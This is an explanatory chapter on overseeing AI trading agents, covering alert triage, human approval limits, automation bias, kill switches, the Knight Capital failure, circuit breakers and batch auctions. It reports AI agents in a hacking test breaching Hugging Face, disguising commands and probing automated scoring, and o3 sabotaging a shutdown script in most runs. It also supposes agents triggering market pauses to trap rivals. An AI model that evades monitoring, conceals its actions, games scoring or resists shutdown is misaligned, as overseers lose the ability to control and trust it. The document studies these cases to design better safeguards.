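The alert that led OpenAI to the break-in came eight days after the attack began, and by then Hugging Face had detected it independently. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that the company missed or did not act on. The alert of 27 June is the most instructive for surveillance because the software worked and staff connected the alert to the right test, but triage and escalation then failed. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not grasp the significance of the agents' messages in early July. The warnings were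 probably hard to recognise partly because agents in a hacking test are supposed to act suspiciously, so a real warning looked much like ordinary activity.

Reviewing the records afterwards was slow and expensive too. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts and had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. They estimate that they used about $400,000 of computing credit, or roughly $300 per transcript, though some of this paid for experiments. In about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, an agent had disguised which command it was running, always on a small scale.

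The agents' reasoning was available, but explanations of why they attacked still differ. OpenAI describes the agents as looking for the solutions to their tasks, while Wijk and colleagues conclude that they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scoring worked. The difference matters for prevention because hiding the solutions would do little to stop agents that are studying the scoring.

OpenAI has since extended its AI monitoring of agents' reasoning, and says the new system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. The company made this estimate already knowing what to look for, and the estimate does not show how many harmless runs the monitor would also flag. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of the system finding something concerning. That would be much faster than eight days, but the 2010 flash crash was largely over in about half an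 hour.

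## Human approval and kill switches

An alert prevents harm only if a person or a program can act on it in time. A firm can have someone approve an agent's actions before they happen, or let the agent act and keep the means to stop it. Approval suits slow agents, but with fast ones the firm has to rely on stopping them. It then also has to deal with the orders and holdings a stopped agent leaves behind.

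### Forms of human oversight

The FSB's June 2026 draft guidance lists six common forms of human oversight. It doesn't match them to speeds of action, so the last column is a rough guide.

| Form | What a person does | Speed of action it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Human-in-the-loop | Approves every decision | Minutes or more between actions |
| AI-in-the-loop | Responds to alerts from monitoring software | Seconds, if a few minutes of harm is tolerable |
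| Human-on-the-loop | Checks periodically, or steps in when the agent is unsure | Seconds, with the same condition |
| Human-in-command | Decides in advance how much autonomy the agent has and sets its limits | Any speed |
| Kill switch | Halts or restricts the agent | Any speed if software can trigger it, otherwise minutes |
| Contestability | Hears appeals from people the decision affected | Any speed, if the result can be undone |

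The draft's example of human-in-the-loop control is the approval of a health insurance claim, where accuracy matters more than speed. Its example of contestability is a customer appealing against a refused loan. Appeals are less useful in a stock market because the buyer may already have resold the shares.

A firm can combine these forms. The pension fund's manager could set the agent's limits, approve the decision to buy 10,000 shares, and let the agent place the fifty small orders without further approval while software monitors them for problems.

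### How many decisions a person can approve

A reviewer who needs 30 seconds for each decision can make 960 in an eight-hour day. An agent that sends 100 orders a second sends that many in 9.6 seconds. The number of reviewers needed to keep up is the rate of decisions multiplied by the time each one takes, so this agent would need 100 × 30 = 3,000 reviewers working at once. The pension fund's fifty orders would take one reviewer 25 minutes in total, spread over several hours.

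Even when there are enough reviewers, requests have to wait. If requests arrive at random and some take much longer to judge than others, a standard formula from queueing theory gives the average time from request to decision as

s ÷ (1 − u)

where s is the average time a review takes and u is the share of the reviewer's time that reviews fill. With 30-second reviews, a reviewer who is busy half the time answers in one minute on average. At 90% the average is five minutes, and at 98% it is 25 minutes. A firm that keeps its reviewers fully occupied to save money will therefore have them approving orders based on old prices. It could make each approval expire after a minute, but the agent would then have to submit many of the requests again, which lengthens the queue.

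### Why approving only large transactions is not enough

The FSB's draft suggests requiring human approval, or approval by two people, for transactions above a certain value. This saves reviewers' time and protects against a single disastrous payment, but not against many small ones. Suppose a company requires approval for payments above $100,000, and a fault makes its agent pay 20,000 invoices of $500 twice. No reviewer sees a request, and the company loses $10 million, at least until it can recover the money.

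A threshold on the running total would work better. If the agent needs approval for each additional $1 million it spends, it has to stop after 2,000 invoices, and the reviewer has a chance to notice the duplicates. The total must cover all of the company's agents, or ten agents could each spend just under $1 million without approval.

Neither threshold would catch the misleading offers described earlier, because the agent cancels them before they trade and so they cost nothing. To catch them, the firm would need a trigger based on behaviour. The draft suggests requiring approval for high-risk actions and for steps outside the scope that people originally gave the agent. In its final guidance, published on 15 October, the FSB asks firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek approval, according to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic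 AI*. Choosing those triggers raises the specification problem again, because somebody has to define in advance which behaviour is risky.

### Reviewers who approve too readily

People tend to accept a machine's suggestion even when they have the information to see that it is wrong. Psychologists call this automation bias. The best-known experiments come from aviation and medicine, not trading.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, had students monitor instruments in a simulated flight. Some had a computer aid that usually alerted them when something needed attention. Students with the aid noticed 59% of the events it failed to flag, while students without an aid noticed 97% of those events. When the aid's recommendation was wrong, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though instruments they knew to be accurate contradicted it.

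Experience helps reviewers resist wrong suggestions, but not enough. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify breast scans, with suggestions presented as coming from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists chose the right category for 82% of the scans when the suggestion was correct and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80% and 20%. A reviewer who spends 30 seconds on an agent's order, with the agent's own justification on the screen, is in a similar position.

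Rarity makes mistakes harder to spot. *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) reports that people searching for objects in cluttered images, much as airport staff screen baggage, missed 7% of the objects when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. If one order in 1,000 is harmful, a reviewer who checks 960 requests a day sees about one harmful order a day.

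The FSB's draft advises firms to reward reviewers for the quality of their decisions and to investigate "rubber-stamping", where reviewers approve everything without changes. But the approval rate alone is a poor measure of how carefully someone reviews. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, a perfect reviewer still approves 99.9% of requests, almost the same as a careless reviewer who approves them all. Anthropic reports that users of its programming agent, Claude Code, approve 93% of the agent's requests for permission, but this figure doesn't show how many of those approvals were mistakes.

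A firm can learn more by slipping in false requests that a reviewer ought to reject and that the software will never carry out. Ten a day for each reviewer would add about 1% to the workload and provide 200 tests in a month of 20 working days. Harmful requests would also seem more common, which might keep reviewers more alert. But the false requests have to resemble real errors, and a firm can only imitate errors it has thought of.

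### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was an American broker that handled about 10% of trading in listed American shares. On 1 August 2012, its software bought and sold shares by mistake for about 45 minutes while staff tried to find the fault. The fullest account is the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied most of the findings. The software followed fixed rules, but an AI agent would have been about as hard to stop.

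The fault was in a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones for the exchanges. The program had included a function named Power Peg, which Knight stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. Power Peg relied on a counter to stop sending small orders once the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program without testing whether Power Peg still worked.

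In July 2012 Knight prepared for a new scheme for private investors' orders at the New York Stock Exchange. Its new code was meant to replace old code called Power Peg, and reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician copied the new code to only seven of the eight servers. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check the work, and nobody noticed the mistake.

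| Time on 1 August | What happened |
|---|---|
| From 8.01 a.m. | An internal system sends staff 97 emails that mention the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acts on them. |
| 9.30 a.m. | The market opens. The eighth server runs Power Peg without its counter and keeps sending orders for customers whose orders are already complete. |
| Soon after the opening | Senior staff see large holdings build up in an internal account but cannot quickly tell where they come from. |
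| During the next 45 minutes | Staff remove the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly. More customers' orders now activate Power Peg, and the problem gets worse. |
| About 10.15 a.m. | Knight stops sending the orders. |

The repair attempt was a reasonable guess, since new code often causes new faults, but it left the old code running on all eight servers. If customers' orders were spread evenly among the servers, the share reaching faulty code would have risen from one-eighth to 100%.

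By the end, 212 customer orders had led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 companies and sold short about $3.15 billion in 74 others. It lost over $460 million, or about $10 million per minute of trading, although the final loss depended on how Knight disposed of the positions. The trading also affected other investors. In 37 of the stocks, Knight's trades made up more than half of the volume and the price moved by more than 10%.

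Human approval would not have prevented this. The 212 orders were genuine, so a reviewer would have been right to approve every one. Checking the resulting trades at 30 seconds each would have taken more than 33,000 hours. A value threshold would also have failed, because the average trade was about 100 shares.

Knight's internal account had a limit of $2 million, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block an order. The unwanted positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so an automatic stop at the limit would have halted the trading within about a second. A program that compared the orders entering the router with those leaving it would also have found the fault.

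One of Knight's trading groups already had strategies that shut down automatically when losses passed a limit. The firm's main monitoring screen fell behind when trading was heavy, generated no alerts and did not display the limits, so staff had to remember them. Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when it lost nearly $7.5 million after a desk continued to use test data when the market opened. It fixed only the system involved. Knight paid $12 million to settle what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the Market Access Rule.

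### The parts of a kill switch

At Knight, people were watching the positions grow and were technically able to disconnect the router, but according to the SEC they lacked clear guidance on when to do so. A working kill switch needs a trigger, someone or something with authority to use it, a signal that reaches the agent, a way to cancel open orders, and a plan for the positions that remain.

Delay in any part adds to the damage. Suppose a faulty agent trades $1 million of shares a second (all figures in this table are invented).

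| | Software decides | The person watching decides | The person watching must ask a manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing the fault | 0.1 seconds | 30 seconds | 30 seconds |
| Deciding to stop | None | 10 seconds | 5 minutes |
| Sending the signal and cancelling orders | 1 second | 1 second | 1 second |
| Shares traded in the meantime | $1.1 million | $41 million | $331 million |

A trigger can be too insensitive, like the emails at Knight, or too sensitive. If a firm runs 200 agents and each agent's trigger goes off by mistake on one trading day in 1,000, it will have a false stop about once every five trading days. Staff may then raise the threshold until the trigger no longer protects the firm. The trigger should also rely on information from outside the agent, such as the exchange's record of its trades, because an agent that has miscounted its holdings will report the wrong number with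 no sign of an error.

Human oversight fails when the people who can see a problem aren't allowed to act, or are afraid to. Someone who halts a profitable agent by mistake has to explain an obvious loss, but can share the blame for any harm done while waiting for more information. Europe's RTS 6 requires a firm's compliance staff to have direct access to the kill switch or be in contact at all times with someone who does. Private investors have no compliance staff. A Robinhood customer can disconnect an agent at any time, but the agent may be trading while the customer is asleep.

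A stop command has to reach every copy of the software. If it had missed one of Knight's eight servers, it could have left the faulty one running. The firm must also make sure that an AI agent cannot interfere with the command. In 2025 Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous AI capabilities, gave models a series of mathematics problems and warned them that a script would shut down their computer before they had finished. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the script in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 when explicitly instructed to allow the shutdown. The model is now old and the set-up was artificial, but however common the behaviour is, the switch should cut off the agent's access to the market from a system that the agent has no permission to change.

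Cancelling open orders takes time as well. Suppose an agent has 5,000 orders on various exchanges and may send at most 100 messages a second. Cancelling the orders one at a time would take 50 seconds, because the message limit also applies to cancellations. A single command to cancel everything avoids this delay. Disconnecting the agent can be worse than doing nothing if its orders stay in the order book with nobody managing them. Many exchanges therefore offer to cancel a member's orders automatically when its connection fails, and EU rules require trading venues to be able to cancel orders for a member that cannot do so itself. Some orders will still trade before the cancellation arrives.

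Closing the remaining positions comes last and can be the most expensive part. When Knight's orders stopped, it still held about $6.65 billion of unwanted long and short positions. A firm in that situation can sell quickly and push prices against itself, or sell slowly and risk prices moving against it in the meantime. It could also limit the risk by buying something that rises when its holdings fall, but that means more trading just after it has lost control of its trading. The firm should choose among these options beforehand, because a kill switch that automatically sells everything could turn one agent's fault into a wave of selling.

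### What stopping can damage

Stopping an agent in the middle of a transaction may be more dangerous than letting it run. Suppose an agent has bought $100 million of shares and is selling $100 million of share-index futures to hedge them against a fall in the market. If the firm stops it after it has sold only $40 million of futures, the other $60 million of shares is unprotected, and a 5% fall costs the firm $3 million that a complete hedge would have saved. The kill switch should therefore let the agent, or simpler software, finish the hedge unless the hedge is what went wrong.

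Shutting off a system can also harm other firms. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for February record that members of the consortium, a group of industry and academic experts that meets with British regulators, raised the case of a kill switch that shuts off one system and impedes payments across the financial system. Market makers pose a similar problem. In 2010, automatic pauses at many firms left some shares with almost no offers. The Dubai Financial Services Authority's *Frontier and agentic AI* (2026) says that in cyber defence, actions that protect individual institutions can together amplify disruption across them.

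These costs don't mean that firms should hesitate in every case. Let p be the probability that the agent is faulty, H the loss that stopping would avoid if it is, and C the cost of stopping it if it is working properly. On average, stopping is the better choice if pH is greater than (1 − p)C, which is the same as

p > C ÷ (C + H)

Knight lost an average of about $50 million every five minutes. If disconnecting a healthy router for five minutes would have cost $1 million (an invented figure), staff should have disconnected it once they thought there was a 2% chance it was at fault. They kept it connected and looked for the cause, which makes sense only when stopping is very expensive. If wrongly stopping a payment system and wrongly leaving it running would each cost $50 million, the threshold is 50%. Staff can't estimate these numbers well during an emergency, so a firm needs to work out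 each agent's threshold in advance and give it to the people on duty.

### Stopping completely or in stages

The FSB's draft describes kill switches that range from complete shutdown to a gradual handover from the agent to people. A firm could build the gradual version in stages, as in this invented example.

| Stage | What the agent may do | What triggers the stage |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Trade within its usual limits | |
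| Slower | Trade at a tenth of its usual speed and size | Prices move unusually fast |
| Reducing | Send only orders that shrink a holding or complete a hedge | Losses reach half of the daily limit |
| Approval | Propose orders for a person to approve | Losses reach the daily limit |
| Stopped | Nothing | At any stage, the firm's records disagree with the exchange's |

The early stages cost little, so the firm can trigger them on weak evidence. In the formula, a smaller C lowers the probability at which acting makes sense. A market maker that quotes a tenth of its usual amount also harms liquidity less than one that leaves the market. The AFM gives a similar example of a model designed to trade more cautiously in unusual market conditions.

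Handing over to people is the hardest stage. An agent that sent 100 orders a second must slow down by a factor of 3,000 before one reviewer who spends 30 seconds on each order can keep up. The reviewer also takes over at the worst moment, knowing little about what the agent was trying to do. If many firms use the reducing stage during a crash, their agents will all be selling at once, which is the spiral described earlier.

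Reducing an agent's autonomy gradually also depends on software that still works. At Knight, a rule allowing only the orders needed to complete a customer's purchase would have failed, because the router no longer tracked how much it had bought. Firms should stop an agent completely when they can't trust its record of its own actions, and reduce its autonomy in stages when it works as designed but conditions have changed. In either case, software should take the first step, and people should decide when the agent may start again.

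### How much human control is realistic?

Regulators differ, at least in emphasis, on how much to expect of people. Breeden doubts that people can approve everything agents do. She concluded that agents may need more sophisticated governance and accountability, since existing rules did not anticipate them. The Dutch regulator AFM's *Human involvement and clear responsibility crucial when deploying AI in capital markets* (2026) announces its study of AI in markets. The study's summary calls ongoing human oversight "essential", and says that trading models must remain controllable and that a firm is responsible for its model's trading however opaque the model is. In the study's pessimistic scenario for the coming decade, people are "no longer meaningfully in the loop".

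Firms have sided mostly with Breeden. Jakubowski (2026), in *BoE told 'human-in-the-loop' model is breaking down as AI scales*, reported in February that industry participants thought established ideas of control were under strain. The Bank of England's minutes of that month's AI Consortium meeting record the same concern about firms moving agents from the back office to market-facing work. Members also discussed how agents may shorten decision times so much that it becomes hard to use kill switches and other established ways of escalating a problem in time. According to the June minutes, members observed that a human in the loop may not be practical in all contexts and suggested more wargaming, in which staff rehearse how a system might fail. The minutes record members' views, not the Bank's policy, and many members work for firms that would have to pay for reviewers.

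Users of AI agents seem to be making the same shift on their own, from approving actions to stepping in. In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (2026), Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code let it act without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users were still supervising the agent, and they interrupted it in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. This is a sensible way to supervise a programming agent, whose mistakes a user can often undo, but it is riskier with trades.

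The argument for requiring human control is that firms will otherwise use speed as an excuse for not supervising their agents. A firm whose agent is too fast to supervise chose that speed and could have chosen a lower one. A pension fund loses little if its agent waits a minute for approval of an unusual order. A market maker cannot wait, because its quotes would be out of date, so a rule requiring approval of every order would effectively ban automated market making. The AFM does not propose such a rule. In its summary, it asks for oversight of how models behave, which is compatible with Breeden's view that people cannot approve each action.

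The disagreement is about what counts as control. The FSB's final guidance partly agrees with the AFM, since it says that more intensive human oversight will be critical in higher-risk uses, CNA reports. It also drops the draft's suggestion that firms treat agents as "synthetic employees", because agents do not reason like people and may interpret goals in unexpected ways. A manager can often trust an employee who has done a job well for a year to handle a slightly different one, but that inference is weaker for an agent. An agent's actions and capabilities can also change when it gains new tools or receives new prompts, according to the guidance as quoted in PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026). Approving an agent once, before launch, is therefore not enough.

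Breeden is right about approval, because no plausible number of reviewers could keep up with a fast agent. But the AFM's demand that models remain controllable is reasonable, and a supervisor can test it without counting the people watching a firm's screens. The supervisor could have the firm introduce a harmless fault into a copy of its system, without warning the staff on duty, then record how long they take to stop the agent, how many orders remain open and what the firm does with the positions. Knight would have failed this test even though senior staff were watching its positions on the morning of 1 August.

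## Pausing or slowing a whole market

A kill switch stops one firm's agents, so it does little when many firms sell at once and each firm's software is working as intended. Trading venues can respond with a circuit breaker, a rule that pauses all trading in an asset or a whole market after a large price move. One example is the five-second pause in futures trading that preceded the recovery in 2010.

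### How a pause works

American exchanges keep each share's price within a moving range, under a scheme called limit up–limit down (LULD) that the SEC approved in 2012 in response to the flash crash. The LULD Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) sets out the current limits. Shares in large companies and many exchange-traded funds can trade up to 5% either side of their average price over the previous five minutes, and most other shares up to 10%. Shares priced at $3 or less have wider ranges, and the range for large companies doubles in the last 25 minutes of the day.

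Suppose a large company's shares have averaged $25.00 over the past five minutes (the times and the reopening price are invented).

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 11:00:00 | Trades may take place only between $23.75 and $26.25. |
| 11:00:40 | Heavy selling brings the cheapest offer down to $23.75, which starts a 15-second countdown. Trading continues within the range. |
| 11:00:55 | Some of the shares on offer at $23.75 are still there, so the company's main exchange declares a five-minute pause on all venues. |
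| 11:00:55 to 11:05:55 | Traders can enter and cancel orders, but nothing trades. |
| 11:05:55 | The exchange matches the waiting orders in an auction at a single price, $24.20. The new range is $22.99 to $25.41. |

If buyers had taken all the shares at $23.75 within the 15 seconds, or the sellers had withdrawn them, trading would not have paused. Prices reached a limit 97,195 times in 2025, but only 10,763 of those episodes, about 43 per trading day, led to a pause. Under the LULD Plan, the exchange can extend a pause by another five minutes.

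Because the range follows the recent average, it catches sudden moves and misses steady ones. A share that falls at a constant rate could lose half its value in an hour without a pause, since its price would never be 5% below the average of the last five minutes.

The circuit breaker for the whole American stock market compares the S&P 500 index with its previous close, so it catches a slow fall. A fall of 7% stops all share trading for 15 minutes, a fall of 13% stops it for another 15, and a fall of 20% closes the market for the day. The first two levels don't apply after 3.25 p.m.

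Overnight trading will have weaker protection. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) allows prices to move 20% either way between 9 p.m. and 4 a.m., with a planned start on 6 December. A $25 share could trade from $20 to $30. The minimum distance to each limit is $3 for shares that closed at $1 or more, so a $5 share could fall to $2. Reaching a limit will not trigger an automatic pause. The main exchange may choose to halt a share, but trading in it will not resume that night, so that it reopens when more people are trading.

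### China's four-day circuit breaker

China introduced its first market-wide circuit breaker on 4 January 2016. A 5% fall in the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, paused trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall closed the market for the day. The breaker closed the market on its first day and again three days later. HKEX's *Notification on Circuit Breaker Announcement* (2016), a series of notices from Hong Kong's exchange, gives the times.

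| | 4 January | 7 January |
|---|---|---|
| Index down 5%, trading pauses | 1.12 p.m. | 9.42 a.m. |
| Trading resumes | 1.27 p.m. | 9.57 a.m. |
| Index down 7%, market closes | 1.33 p.m. | 9.58 a.m. |
| Trading time between pause and closure | 6 minutes | 1 minute |

After the first closure, some commentators blamed the breaker for the fall. The China Securities Regulatory Commission defended it before trading began on 5 January, in answers published in Science and Technology Daily's *证监会发声明回应大股东减持、熔断机制* (2016). The commission said that a pause gives investors time to cool off, limits how much programme trading amplifies rises and falls, and leaves time to deal with technical faults. It thought the breaker had helped somewhat on 4 January and expected the market to need time to adjust.

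On 7 January the market was open for about 13 minutes in all, and the commission suspended the breaker that evening. In a statement quoted in SHINE's *Regulator dumps circuit breaker*, the commission said the breaker was not the main reason for the falls but had done more harm than good, because a "magnet effect" led investors to sell as the index approached a threshold. Investors had other reasons to sell that week, as the yuan had dropped sharply and a ban on sales by major shareholders was about to expire. The commission's next chairman, Liu Shiyu, ruled out bringing the breaker back in the next few years, according to International Business Times' *China rules out stock market circuit breaker next few years*.

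China's thresholds were unusually close together. World Finance's *China scraps its circuit breaker mechanism* (2016) reports that once an index had fallen far enough to pause trading, a further fall of two percentage points closed the market. In America, the index has to fall another six points after the first pause just to trigger a second one.

### 24 August 2015: over a thousand pauses

America's single-share pauses had failed in a different way a few months earlier. Share prices were falling around the world on the morning of Monday 24 August 2015. According to the SEC staff research note *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015), E-mini futures fell by their 5% limit before the stock market opened.

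Exchange-traded funds (ETFs) were affected most. An ETF holds a basket of shares, and investors trade the fund itself on an exchange. Arbitrageurs keep its price close to the value of the basket. If the basket is worth $100 and the fund trades at $95, they buy the fund and sell the shares until the gap closes. To do this, they need to know what the shares are worth and be able to trade both the fund and the shares.

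That morning they often could do neither. The New York Stock Exchange opens shares partly by hand on volatile days, and by 9.35 a.m., five minutes after the official start, it had opened trading in only 38% of its S&P 500 companies. The number of ETF shares on offer near the current price was more than 90% below normal. These figures come from the SEC staff's summary, reproduced in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*. An arbitrageur who bought a cheap fund also risked a trading pause before they could sell it.

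InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* reports 1,278 trading pauses that day. Just 327 ETFs and similar products accounted for 1,058 of them, while 80% of such products had none. Some pauses came within a minute of the share opening or reopening, according to ICI, the American fund industry's trade body. The limits also often held back a recovery. BlackRock's *US Equity Market Structure* (2015) counts 773 pauses at the upper limit and 505 at the lower one. BlackRock sells ETFs, so it has an interest in blaming the exchanges' rules, but its counts add up to the SEC's total of 1,278.

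Gerig and Murphy, in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, trace the pauses to a surge in trading combined with a withdrawal of liquidity. They find that funds which normally moved with the S&P 500 were more likely to pause. The pauses were partly a result of these conditions and did not start the fall, but they made it harder for arbitrageurs to correct prices that were already wrong.

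Meanwhile, the breaker for the whole market never triggered. Shares in the largest S&P 500 fund fell as much as 8% below Friday's close, past the 7% threshold. But the official index showed a fall of only 5.2%, because it used Friday's prices for stocks that had not yet opened in New York. If half of an index has not opened and the other half has fallen by 8%, an index calculated this way falls by only 4%. The data that a trigger uses can be least accurate when the trigger is most needed.

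### Why a threshold can attract prices

*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) presents a mathematical model of the magnet effect. In the model, two groups of investors disagree about how well a share will do, and the optimists borrow money to buy more of it. As long as the market is open, they can keep their debts covered by selling a little each time the price drops.

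Investors cannot sell their shares while the market is closed. Suppose an optimist has $100 of savings and has borrowed another $100 to hold $200 of shares. If the shares lose half their value during the closure, the savings are gone. Optimists therefore want to repay their loans before a closure, which means selling shares to pessimists, who will buy only at a lower price. Traders anticipate this, so the price starts to move towards the pessimists' valuation before it reaches the threshold for a closure. Small pieces of bad news then have larger effects, volatility rises, and the price becomes more likely to reach the threshold than it would have been without a circuit breaker.

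Nobody in the model panics or misunderstands the rule. The circuit breaker harms investors who trade to share risk, but it can protect those who would otherwise have speculated on mistaken beliefs, so its overall effect on investors can be good or bad.

It is difficult to find the magnet effect in data, because a price near a threshold often reaches it by chance. In a market that moves at random without a trend, the probability that an index falls a further g percent before the close is

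2Φ(−g ÷ v)

where v is the standard deviation of price moves over the rest of the day, in percent, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The table gives the result for the two countries' thresholds, at two invented levels of volatility.

| Further fall needed | v = 2% | v = 4% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points (China, from 5% to 7%) | 32% | 62% |
| 6 points (America, from 7% to 13%) | 0.3% | 13% |

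Even without a magnet effect, China's design would often have turned a pause into a closure. The speed of the second closure is better evidence of the effect. If v was 2%, a fall of two percentage points was about 15 times the typical move for one minute of trading. That is consistent with traders rushing to get out, though sell orders that built up during the pause could have produced the same fall.

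### The evidence for and against

Chen and colleagues report that market data support their model's predictions, including heavier trading and more volatile prices near the threshold. The Chinese regulator reached a similar view after four days of experience.

*从我国股市磁吸效应看熔断机制的适用性*, a study of Chinese shares in 2015, found no magnet effect around the 10% daily limits on individual shares. It did find that falls in the whole market strengthened the pull of those limits, especially for large companies, but it still recommended trying a circuit breaker for market-wide falls. But daily limits are a weak test of whether circuit breakers have a magnet effect, because shareholders can still sell at the limit price if they find a buyer, whereas nobody can trade in a closed market.

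The best test of America's market-wide circuit breaker came in March 2020, when fear of the pandemic triggered it four times. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* compares trading around those pauses. Prices were more volatile just after reopening, and the gap between bids and offers was wider, but trading volume rose and investors bought more of the shares that had fallen furthest. The study concludes that the pauses helped to stabilise the market. It provides less evidence about the minutes before a pause, when a magnet effect would appear. The index did not reach the 13% threshold on any of the four days. That is a better record than China's, but four cases are very few.

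The main argument for a circuit breaker is that it can interrupt a run. *Circuit breakers and market runs* (Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter, 2024) calls breakers the standard regulatory tool for this purpose, but a poorly understood one. The earlier example of a fund deciding whether to sell shows how a breaker could discourage selling or encourage it. The fund sold once it thought there was a 9% chance that the others would. Suppose a pause attracts buyers, so that a fund which holds during a mass sale loses 12% instead of 20%. The fund then sells only if it puts the chance above 33%. If the pause instead traps the fund and raises that loss to 25%, the fund sells once it puts the chance at 6%.

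### Agents that know where the threshold is

An AI agent would have little trouble learning about a circuit breaker. An LLM agent can read the rule, and a reinforcement learning agent can learn from the thousands of trading pauses in individual shares each year. Market-wide pauses are so rare that a reinforcement learning agent would have to learn about them in a simulator.

Suppose selling early costs an agent 0.5% of its holdings, and being caught in a closure costs it 5%. The agent then benefits from selling early if the chance of a closure is above 10%. With thresholds like China's, that chance is already 32% when trading resumes in the table's calmer market, so every such agent sells at once. With thresholds six points apart, the chance is 0.3% and they all hold. But if volatility doubles, the chance rises to 13% and they sell, and their own selling can double the volatility. Human traders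 face the same incentive, but their sales would be more spread out.

Agents that plan ahead might sell before the others do. If most sell when the index is down 6%, an agent does better by selling at 5.5%, and the next one at 5%, so the rush would begin well before the threshold for a pause. An agent could also profit from causing a pause. In a thinly traded share, it might push the price to the limit with a few real orders that no rule about order size would catch, knowing that the pause will leave a rival unable to hedge.

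An exchange could make the threshold harder to anticipate by drawing it at random each day, say between 6% and 8%. Agents would then have no single price to sell ahead of, but they might start selling as soon as the index had fallen by nearly 6%, and firms would find it harder to plan for a pause. Wide gaps between thresholds look safer on this reasoning, as do short pauses, because agents caught in a short pause lose less.

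### A market-wide stop for faulty AI

Breeden asked in June 2026 whether markets need guardrails, similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, that would limit or stop trading across the market "if faulty AI models cause market meltdown". She raised this as a subject for research, not as a plan. A price-based circuit breaker stops trading for everyone, whatever the cause, but a stop aimed at faulty AI would need more information than prices.

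First, venues would have to tell AI orders from others. Firms could label each order, but someone has to decide what the label covers. Suppose an LLM picks the share, a neural network splits the order and fixed rules send it. A label for any AI involvement would cover that order, and perhaps most other trading as well. If the label covered only orders that an LLM sends directly, firms could easily avoid it by passing orders through a simpler program. Firms would also have a reason not to label their agents, because unlabelled agents could keep trading during a stop.

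Even if every AI order were correctly labelled, stopping only those orders could make a crash worse. Suppose investors are placing orders to sell $100 million of shares a minute, $50 million of it through AI agents, and orders to buy $80 million, $60 million of it through AI agents. Sell orders exceed buy orders by $20 million. Without the agents, $50 million of sell orders and $20 million of buy orders remain, so the gap grows to $30 million in a much thinner market. To avoid this, the stop would have to apply only to AI orders that add to the imbalance, or to all orders.

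Deciding what should trigger a pause or slowdown is harder still. Prices also fall sharply when a war starts or a large bank fails, and agents that sell on such news are not faulty. A supervisor could watch how much new selling each fall in price sets off, or how many agents that run on the same model have suddenly begun to trade alike, but both measures can also rise in response to real news. Notice from the model's supplier that the model has a fault would be a clearer signal. The supplier could also withdraw the model, which would reach every customer at once and need no labels. However, this would also stop agents that were halfway through a hedge or a payment.

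A stop must also cover every place where an agent could trade instead. The American price limits apply to all exchanges and off-exchange venues for shares, but not to options. Even with one plan and one supervisor, regulators took two years after the flash crash to approve them. If New York stopped AI orders and London did not, an agent could sell a related fund in London, and everyone in New York could use the price there to judge what to expect on reopening. No authority can order a stop in all these markets together.

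For now, a circuit breaker that applies regardless of who is trading seems the more practical safeguard. It doesn't depend on a definition of AI, and no firm can escape it by mislabelling its orders. But it triggers only after prices have moved a long way, so it won't stop a fault that does its damage without moving them.

### Trading in batches

Slowing the market all the time is an alternative to stopping it in emergencies. In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015), the economists Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim proposed replacing continuous trading with frequent batch auctions. The exchange would collect orders for, say, a tenth of a second, then match them all at one price.

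Suppose that during one interval, buyers bid for 400 shares at up to £10.04, 300 at up to £10.02 and 500 at up to £10.00. Sellers offer 300 at £9.99 or more and 500 at £10.02 or more. The exchange adds up how many shares people would buy and sell at each price.

| Price | Shares wanted | Shares offered | Shares that can trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| £10.00 | 1,200 | 300 | 300 |
| £10.01 | 700 | 300 | 300 |
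| £10.02 | 700 | 800 | 700 |
| £10.03 | 400 | 800 | 400 |

More shares can trade at £10.02 than at any other price, so everyone who trades pays or receives £10.02. The seller who would have accepted £9.99 also gets £10.02. The sellers who asked for £10.02 offered 500 shares, but buyers want only 400 more, so those sellers split the 400 between them. Orders sent earlier in the interval get no priority.

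Suppose the 500 shares at £10.02 belong to a market maker, and news arrives that makes them worth £10.10. In continuous trading, the fastest buyer buys them before the market maker can cancel, and gains 8p a share. In a batch auction, the market maker usually has time to withdraw the offer. If it doesn't, the buyers who have seen the news must outbid each other, which pushes the price towards £10.10. A trader who is 100 microseconds faster than the rest has an advantage only if the news arrives in the last 100 microseconds of the interval, which is one-thousandth of its length.

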